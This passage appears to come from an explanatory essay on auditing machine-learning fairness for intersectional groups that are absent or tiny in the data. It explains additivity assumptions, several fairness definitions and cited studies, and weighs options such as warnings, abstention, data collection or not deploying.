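The test should also match the pattern of missing groups. If the data lack older women of every ethnic group, removing one group at a time is too easy a test, because the remaining data still show how the model treats people of the same age and gender in other ethnic groups. Removing everyone with a given pair of attributes, such as all younger men, would be fairer. With two binary attributes and three known groups, the test is impossible, because removing one group leaves only two, too few to predict the one removed.

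### Which group to measure next

The most useful new data usually come from the missing group itself. In the example with 31 known groups, the 95% range for the missing group changes as follows:

| New data | 95% range |
|---|---|
| None | ±7.1 points |
| Unlimited data on the other 31 groups | ±6.8 points |
| 20 people from the missing group | ±6.4 points |
| 100 people from the missing group | ±5.0 points |
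| 400 people from the missing group | ±3.1 points |

Data on twenty people from the missing group thus narrow the range more than unlimited data on everyone else. They could also reveal a very large departure from the additive prediction of 15%, which would be hard to defend if the model were wrong about 12 of the 20.

If several groups are missing, an auditor could start with the one whose error rate is most likely to change a decision, while also considering how many people the decision would affect and how serious the harm would be. In this example, if the limit is 20%, a group with a predicted error rate of 19% has a 39% chance of exceeding it, while a group with a predicted rate of 15% has an 8% chance. Groups outside the affine hull need attention first because they have no definite prediction.

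The new people should be a random sample of the group. Kawano and colleagues simulated a biased sample of chatbot response ratings by making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be included. The resulting error did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. An auditor who recruits older women mainly through complaints would overestimate the model's error rate for them, and one who recruits them from a clinic's most regular patients could underestimate it.

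## What this means for fairness to intersectional groups

Many fairness audits look at one attribute at a time. For example, an auditor compares selection rates for men and women, then for younger and older people. Even if the rates match in both comparisons, they can still differ among younger men, younger women, older men and older women.

### From fair attributes to fair intersections

That conclusion needs two premises. The first, which the auditor has checked, is that every value of each attribute has the same selection rate. The second, which usually goes unstated, is that the rates of the intersectional groups are additive.

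If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Pick a person at random and let r be the selection rate of that person's intersectional group. Additivity means that

r = b + u1 + … + um

where b is the baseline and each u is the term for the person's value of one attribute. Men and women have the same average rate, so knowing a person's gender doesn't change the expected value of r. This makes r uncorrelated with the gender term, and likewise with the term for every other attribute. The variance of r is its covariance with itself, so

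Var(r) = Cov(r, u1) + … + Cov(r, um) = 0

A quantity with zero variance is constant, so every group with any members has the same rate. The proof works for groups of any size, even if the attributes are correlated.

The choice of scale doesn't matter here, as long as the scale keeps rates in order. For example, if the effects add up in log-odds, the same steps show that r has zero covariance with its own log-odds. But log-odds rise whenever r rises, so the covariance can be zero only if r is constant.

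The single-attribute rates have to be exactly equal. Suppose younger men and older women each make up 45% of applicants, and younger women and older men each make up 5%. A lender approves 50% of younger men, 70% of younger women, 30% of older men and 50% of older women. These rates are additive. Overall, the lender approves 52% of women and 48% of men, and 52% of younger people and 48% of older people. Many auditors would accept gaps of 4 points, but the gap between younger women and older men is 40 points.

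Without additivity, the argument fails even when the single-attribute rates are identical. Here are the rates of another lender, whose four groups of applicants are the same size:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Older | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| All | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Every single-attribute rate is 40%, but younger men are three times as likely to get a loan as younger women. The interaction contrast is 60 − 20 − 20 + 60 = 80 percentage points. Kearns and colleagues (2018) named this pattern fairness gerrymandering. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) quotes their most extreme example, a classifier that accepts all Black men and all white women but nobody else, and so accepts half of each gender and half of each race.

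Suppose that an audit has no data on older women. An additive model can fit any three rates exactly, so the proof applies to the remaining groups, which are younger men, older men and younger women. If the auditor finds a rate of 40% for men, women, younger people and older people, each of these three groups must have a rate of 40%. But all the women in the audit are younger, so the audit doesn't measure the rate for older women. Under the additive assumption, that rate is 40 + 40 − 40 = 40%. Without the assumption, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If a quarter of all women are older, the true rate for all women could then be anywhere from 30 to 55%.

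Someone who alleges discrimination specific to older women, as the plaintiffs against General Motors did for Black women, is claiming that the interaction contrast is not zero. The additive prediction assumes that this contrast is zero, so an auditor who uses the prediction to certify that the system treats older women fairly is arguing in a circle.

### Three definitions that cover intersections

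Researchers have responded with definitions of fairness that apply to intersectional groups directly. Subgroup fairness, from Kearns and colleagues, requires that for every group G

(share of the population in G) × |rate for G − overall rate| < ε

where ε is a small number that the auditor chooses. For each group in the table above, the left side is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Kearns and colleagues multiply by the group's share because nobody can reliably estimate the rate of a very small group.

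Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that weighting gaps by group size lowers the standard for the people who most need protection. A group half the size is allowed twice the gap. If ε is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a gap of 100 percentage points passes.

The definition can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is correct for 85% of people overall but for only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The left side is 0.007, which passes. If the auditor recruits more of these people until they make up 20% of the data, and both accuracies stay the same, the left side rises to 0.14 and the model fails. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in four data sets by adding members of small groups in stages and retraining the model each time.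 The measured unfairness went up for every small group in two data sets, and at least initially for nearly all of them in the other two.

Differential fairness, from Foulds and colleagues, compares groups by ratios. For every pair of groups G and G′, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ rate for G / rate for G′ ≤ e^ε

Kong traces the idea to the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. That rule corresponds to an ε of 0.22, while the lender in the table has an ε of 1.10. The same standard applies to groups of any size, but ε is harder to estimate for small ones. If a lender has refused all six applicants from one group, the estimated ratio is zero and no finite ε is large enough. Adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal raises the group's estimated rate to 12.5%, but that estimate depends heavily on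 the imaginary cases.

Multicalibration, from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018), requires a risk score to be calibrated for every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. A score is calibrated for a group if, among members who receive a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. To cover intersections, the collection has to include them. If the percentages in the table were readmission rates, a model that gave every patient a score of 40% would be calibrated for men, women, younger patients and older patients, but wrong by 20 points for all four intersections.

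| Definition | What it guarantees for a tiny group | What it guarantees for an empty group |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness | Very little, because the gap counts in proportion to the group's size | Nothing, because a share of zero makes any gap pass |
| Differential fairness | The same standard as for everyone else, but chance dominates the estimate | Nothing, because there is no rate to compare unless imaginary cases supply one |
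| Multicalibration | Accurate average scores, if the group is in the collection and has enough members to check | Nothing, because there are no outcomes to compare with the scores |

So a system can pass all three tests no matter how badly it treats a group with no records. An auditor who reports a pass should list the groups the data covered.

The auditor also has to decide which groups to test, which Kong describes as a dilemma. Auditors can keep splitting groups by further attributes, which has no natural end, or stop at a list of protected groups, which is arbitrary and can miss unfairness within those groups. Splitting further also produces more empty cells. Kong's deeper objection is that all such definitions treat intersectionality as overlapping attributes, when the theory is about overlapping systems of oppression. On that view, equal rates in every cell would still not show that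 the audited system is fair.

### Whether fairness scores can detect an interaction

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, ask whether these measures respond to the kind of discrimination that intersectionality theory describes. They distinguish four kinds of discrimination using the gender gap, the race gap and the interaction contrast, all expressed as differences in probability. The table uses invented rates for four groups of equal size.

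| Kind of discrimination | Gender gap | Race gap | Interaction contrast | White men, white women, Black men, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | yes | no | zero | 60, 40, 60, 40% |
| Multiple | yes | yes | zero | 60, 40, 40, 20% |
| Intersectional | no | no | not zero | 60, 20, 20, 60% |
| Compounded | yes | yes | not zero | 60, 60, 60, 20% |

(Single-axis discrimination can equally be a race gap without a gender gap.)

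Kanubala and Valera's definition of intersectional discrimination is narrow enough to exclude the case closest to Crenshaw's argument, which the category is named after. If a lender disadvantages only Black women, as in the last row, the discrimination counts as compounded, because the average for women includes Black women and so harm to them alone also creates a gender gap. With groups of equal size, the two gaps can both be zero only if Black women have exactly the same rate as white men.

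Their definitions also depend partly on the scale. Suppose the earlier lender, who approves 60% of younger men, 40% of younger women and 30% of older men, approves 16% of older women. In probabilities the interaction contrast is +6 points, so the discrimination counts as compounded. In log-odds there is no interaction, so it counts as multiple. If the rate for older women were 10%, the two labels would swap. The intersectional category doesn't have this problem. As proved at the start of this section, if the single-attribute rates are equal and the cells differ, no scale that keeps rates in order can make the cells additive.

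To test the measures, Kanubala and Valera simulated five sets of 10,000 loan applications, one without bias and one for each kind of discrimination. Gender and race could influence an applicant's education, income and loan terms as well as the decision. Three coefficients, for gender, race and being both female and Black, set the bias in the decision. In that order, they were 0.85, 0.90 and 0 for multiple discrimination; 0, 0 and 2.00 for intersectional discrimination; and 1.00, 0.90 and 1.18 for compounded discrimination.

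Kanubala and Valera applied four measures, including subgroup unfairness and a version of differential fairness, to the decisions. All four scores were lowest for the unbiased data and rose from single-axis to intersectional to multiple to compounded discrimination. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures respond more strongly to additive bias than to interactions.

This ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. Each measure was rescaled so that its lowest score across the data sets was 0 and its highest was 1, which hides the size of the differences. The coefficients for a Black woman add up to 1.75 in the multiple data and 3.08 in the compounded data, so the data sets differ in the amount of bias as well as the kind. The intersectional data also don't match the definition, since a coefficient that affects only Black women would normally create a gender gap and a race gap too. The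 simulated lender approves applicants whose score passes a threshold, so effects that add up in the score need not add up in approval rates.

The invented rates in the table allow a cleaner comparison between multiple discrimination, which is additive (60, 40, 40, 20%), and compounded discrimination that affects only Black women (60, 60, 60, 20%). The highest rate is three times the lowest in both, so differential fairness gives them the same score. Subgroup fairness gives 0.05 for the additive pattern and 0.075 for the compounded one. These measures therefore don't always respond more to additive bias, but their scores don't show which pattern is present. Kanubala and Valera also found that the scores didn't distinguish the two patterns. Every score rose steadily when they gradually strengthened either the separate effects or the interaction.

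An auditor who wants to know whether a harm is specific to an intersection has to report the interaction contrast alongside the fairness score, and state the scale on which the contrast is measured. Neither number is available for a group missing from the data.

### Learning about a group from its relatives

A developer with little or no data on Black women might train a model on Black men, who share their race, and white women, who share their gender. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested this with Californian census data. They trained a small neural network on one group at a time, always with the same number of people, and tested it on Black women. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

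| Outcome | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 75% | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Public health insurance | 74% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Journey to work over 20 minutes | 67% | 63% | 64% | 59% |

The margins of error are 1 to 2 points. For income, the choice of group used to train the network made little difference. For the other two outcomes, training on data from Black women gave the best result.

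Wang and colleagues then trained the network on data from Black men and white women, and replaced some of it with data from Black women. This barely helped the network predict health insurance, so data from the related groups were nearly sufficient. It did help with journeys to work, which suggests a pattern specific to Black women, although the results were noisy. A developer could not have known in advance, from the three outcomes themselves, which could be learned from related groups.

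The experiment is also easier than predicting for a missing group. Wang and colleagues chose the proportions of the mixture by testing on Black women, which requires data on them. The AUC depends only on the ranking of people within the group, so a model could rank Black women well and still predict a risk 20 points too low for all of them. Wang and colleagues set such differences aside because a later adjustment can correct them, but that adjustment needs outcomes from the group.

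Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, create artificial examples of small groups. For African American men under 45, they take one example from each of three "parent" groups: African American men, men under 45, and African Americans under 45. Each example is the embedding of a text or photograph. The method blends the three embeddings, using weights learned by making the blends resemble real members of both the small group and its parent groups. They then train a classifier on real and artificial examples, with equal numbers from each group.

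The table compares this classifier with one trained without any fairness method. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the classifier labels positive, and balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases.

| Data set | False positive rate, worst-off group | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (written answers) | 51% → 35% | 63% → 60% |
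| Twitter hate speech | 46% → 36% | 81% → 81% |
| CelebA (smiling) | 34% → 21% | 81% → 76% |
| Numeracy (written answers) | 46% → 39% | 70% → 69% |

The worst-off and best-off groups both gained in all four. But a classifier can reduce false positives by labelling fewer cases positive, and an auditor who looked only at false positives would miss the true positives lost as a result. On CelebA, balanced accuracy fell by 5 points even though false positives fell, so the share of smiles that the classifier recognised must have dropped by more than 10 points.

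Maheshwari and colleagues also tried blending examples from the wrong parent groups. For African American men under 45, these would be the parents of the opposite group, white women over 45. On the anxiety data, measured unfairness was 0.39 with the right parents, 0.40 with the wrong ones and 0.52 without artificial data. On hate speech, the figures were 0.27, 0.29 and 0.46. Most of the benefit therefore came from having more varied examples, whichever groups they were based on. On CelebA, however, the right parents gave better results than the wrong ones as the number of attributes grew.

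In both cases the method still had real members of the small group to imitate. For an empty group, it would have to reuse weights learned on other groups, which assumes that parent groups combine the same way in every intersection. Maheshwari and colleagues leave groups with no examples to future work.

The best argument for borrowing from related groups is that people are often excluded without it. Two of the five fairness algorithms that Wang and colleagues compared cannot make predictions for groups that were absent from training. If a hospital uses such a system to offer places in a care programme, and the training data included no older women, then older women get no offers, however similar their needs are to those of older men. Borrowing at least gives them a prediction based on people who share their age or sex.

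The argument against the additive assumption is that it ignores whatever is specific to the group. Wang and colleagues warn that relying on it too much can defeat the purpose of considering intersectionality. They point out that gay women and gay men may not share predictive patterns, and that a mathematical pattern in the data doesn't imply a similar pattern in society. They are also uneasy about artificial photographs of under-represented people, some of which they compare to blackface. But they acknowledge that collecting more real photographs can be intrusive or exploitative, and they leave open whether artificial ones are acceptable if no person sees them.

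Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different uses. A borrowed prediction can help a doctor make a decision she has to make anyway, but it is not evidence that a system treats the group fairly, for the same reason that an additive prediction is not.

### Small groups and the burden of proof

Himmelreich and colleagues describe the problem of small groups as a choice between two bad options. An auditor can apply the same standard to every group's measured rate, but these rates mean little for small groups. In a group of one, a model's accuracy is either 0 or 100%. The other option is to relax the standard for small groups, as subgroup fairness does, but this is unjust to them. The problem also affects ordinary combinations of attributes. Three yes/no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 groups, so even an audit of 100,000 people would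 average only 39 per group.

They propose asking whether the model works well enough for each group, rather than equally well for all groups, while accounting for uncertainty. The auditor sets a minimum accuracy c. The optimist's test treats the model as fair unless some group's accuracy is clearly below c. The pessimist's test treats it as unfair unless every group's accuracy is clearly above c.

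Suppose c is 70% and the model is right for 60% of the people in a group. With 25 people in the group, the plausible range for its accuracy is about 44% to 76%, so the model passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. With 1,000 people, the range is 57% to 63%, and the model fails both tests.

When there is no data on a group, the result depends only on the test's presumption. The optimist's test passes the model because there is no evidence against it, while the pessimist's test fails it because there is none in its favour. A developer can also do better on the optimist's test by gathering less evidence. Himmelreich and colleagues found little sign of this in 18 standard data sets, where the optimist's measure tended to rise as they added data, probably because the models improved. But a developer who suspects that a model works badly for older women would still have a reason to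 leave them out of the evaluation.

The simple formula behind both tests fails in very small groups. If a model is right about all six members of a group, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, and the group passes even the pessimist's test. An exact calculation shows that this result is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 61%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises the proposal for relying on large-sample formulas and notes that intervals based on resampling are also unreliable in tiny groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) offers a Bayesian test for such groups.

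*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) applies the same caution to training. Some training methods penalise a model for every gap between groups, including gaps that are due to chance. The paper's method, SAFER, mainly penalises the part of a gap that is larger than chance could explain. On German credit data with about 16 training examples per group, almost no gap was statistically significant. SAFER left the model's predictions about as good as before, while a version that penalised all gaps made them no better than giving everyone a 50% chance. On US income data, SAFER halved the significant gaps with less loss of prediction quality than the other methods. That comparison favours SAFER somewhat, because the measure counts only significant gaps, which SAFER is designed to reduce.

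A significance test can miss real disadvantages in small groups. In a simulation, qualified members of some groups were 15 percentage points less likely to be approved than other qualified people. The test detected this gap in about 95% of runs when a group had 120 qualified members, but in only about 9% when it had five. If a regulator required action only on statistically significant gaps, the smallest groups would almost never qualify. The experiments also exclude groups with fewer than two people, so empty groups are not part of the training or the audit.

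*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges this and recommends treating such groups as unresolved, not as fairly treated. Auditors can then collect more data, combine groups, or adopt rules that don't depend on statistical significance. They can also look for other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how an attribute could affect the outcome. Such evidence can exist even for a group with no records. If a lender's system deducts points for career breaks and for being close to retirement, an auditor can see that it will disadvantage older women before any of them apply.

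### Choosing what to do about an unseen group

A developer who has no data on older women can let the model predict for them with a warning, have it abstain and pass their cases to a person, collect data on them before deploying the model, or not deploy it at all. The right choice depends largely on what would happen to older women without the model.

Suppose a hospital estimates the model's error rate for older women at 15%, with a range of 8 to 22%, as in the example in the previous section. If its doctors, working alone, make errors on 25% of these patients, the model is probably an improvement even at the top of the range. If the doctors' error rate is 12%, the hospital should leave these patients to them. To make this comparison, the hospital needs the doctors' error rate for older women specifically, which it may not know either.

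A warning is useful only if the person who reads it can act on it, as a doctor can by ordering another test and a clerk who has to accept the model's decision can't. The warning should say that the training data included no older women and that the prediction assumes the effects of age and gender add up. A low confidence score doesn't convey this, and the model may not give a low score anyway. If older women are outside the affine hull of the training groups, the additive assumption doesn't determine a prediction for them. Any number the software outputs is then arbitrary, and the developer shouldn't present it as a prediction.

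Abstaining avoids unsupported predictions, but it can exclude people. If a bank's system decides most applications in a minute and sends older women to a queue that takes three weeks, it treats them worse than everyone else even if each final decision is correct. Abstention is fair only if the alternative is about as quick and as good as the automated decision, and the bank should measure both speed and quality.

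Using a model's predictions can also keep a group missing from the data. If the model rejects every older woman who applies for a loan, the bank never learns which of them would have repaid, so the data for the next version of the model will have the same gap. If a person reviews these applications and approves some, the bank gains repayment data, but only on the applicants it approves.

Collecting data directly is the only option that can reveal an interaction, but it requires the people concerned to give up time and privacy so that a system can work as well for them as it already does for others. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that protecting a fairness score is a bad reason not to collect more data, though they do not argue that developers should always collect it. If a group has only a few dozen members in the whole population, no sample will be large enough, and the developer has to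 rely on abstention and on evidence about how the system works.

Not deploying the model treats everyone equally, but only by denying its benefit to the groups it works for, which researchers call levelling down. This is justified when mistakes are serious and hard to reverse and the developer cannot keep the model from being used on the missing group. For example, it would be justified for a model that recommends doses of a dangerous drug if the data lacked older women and hospitals would use the model for them despite a warning on the label. For a system that sends appointment reminders, the same gap would be a reason to collect data while the system runs.
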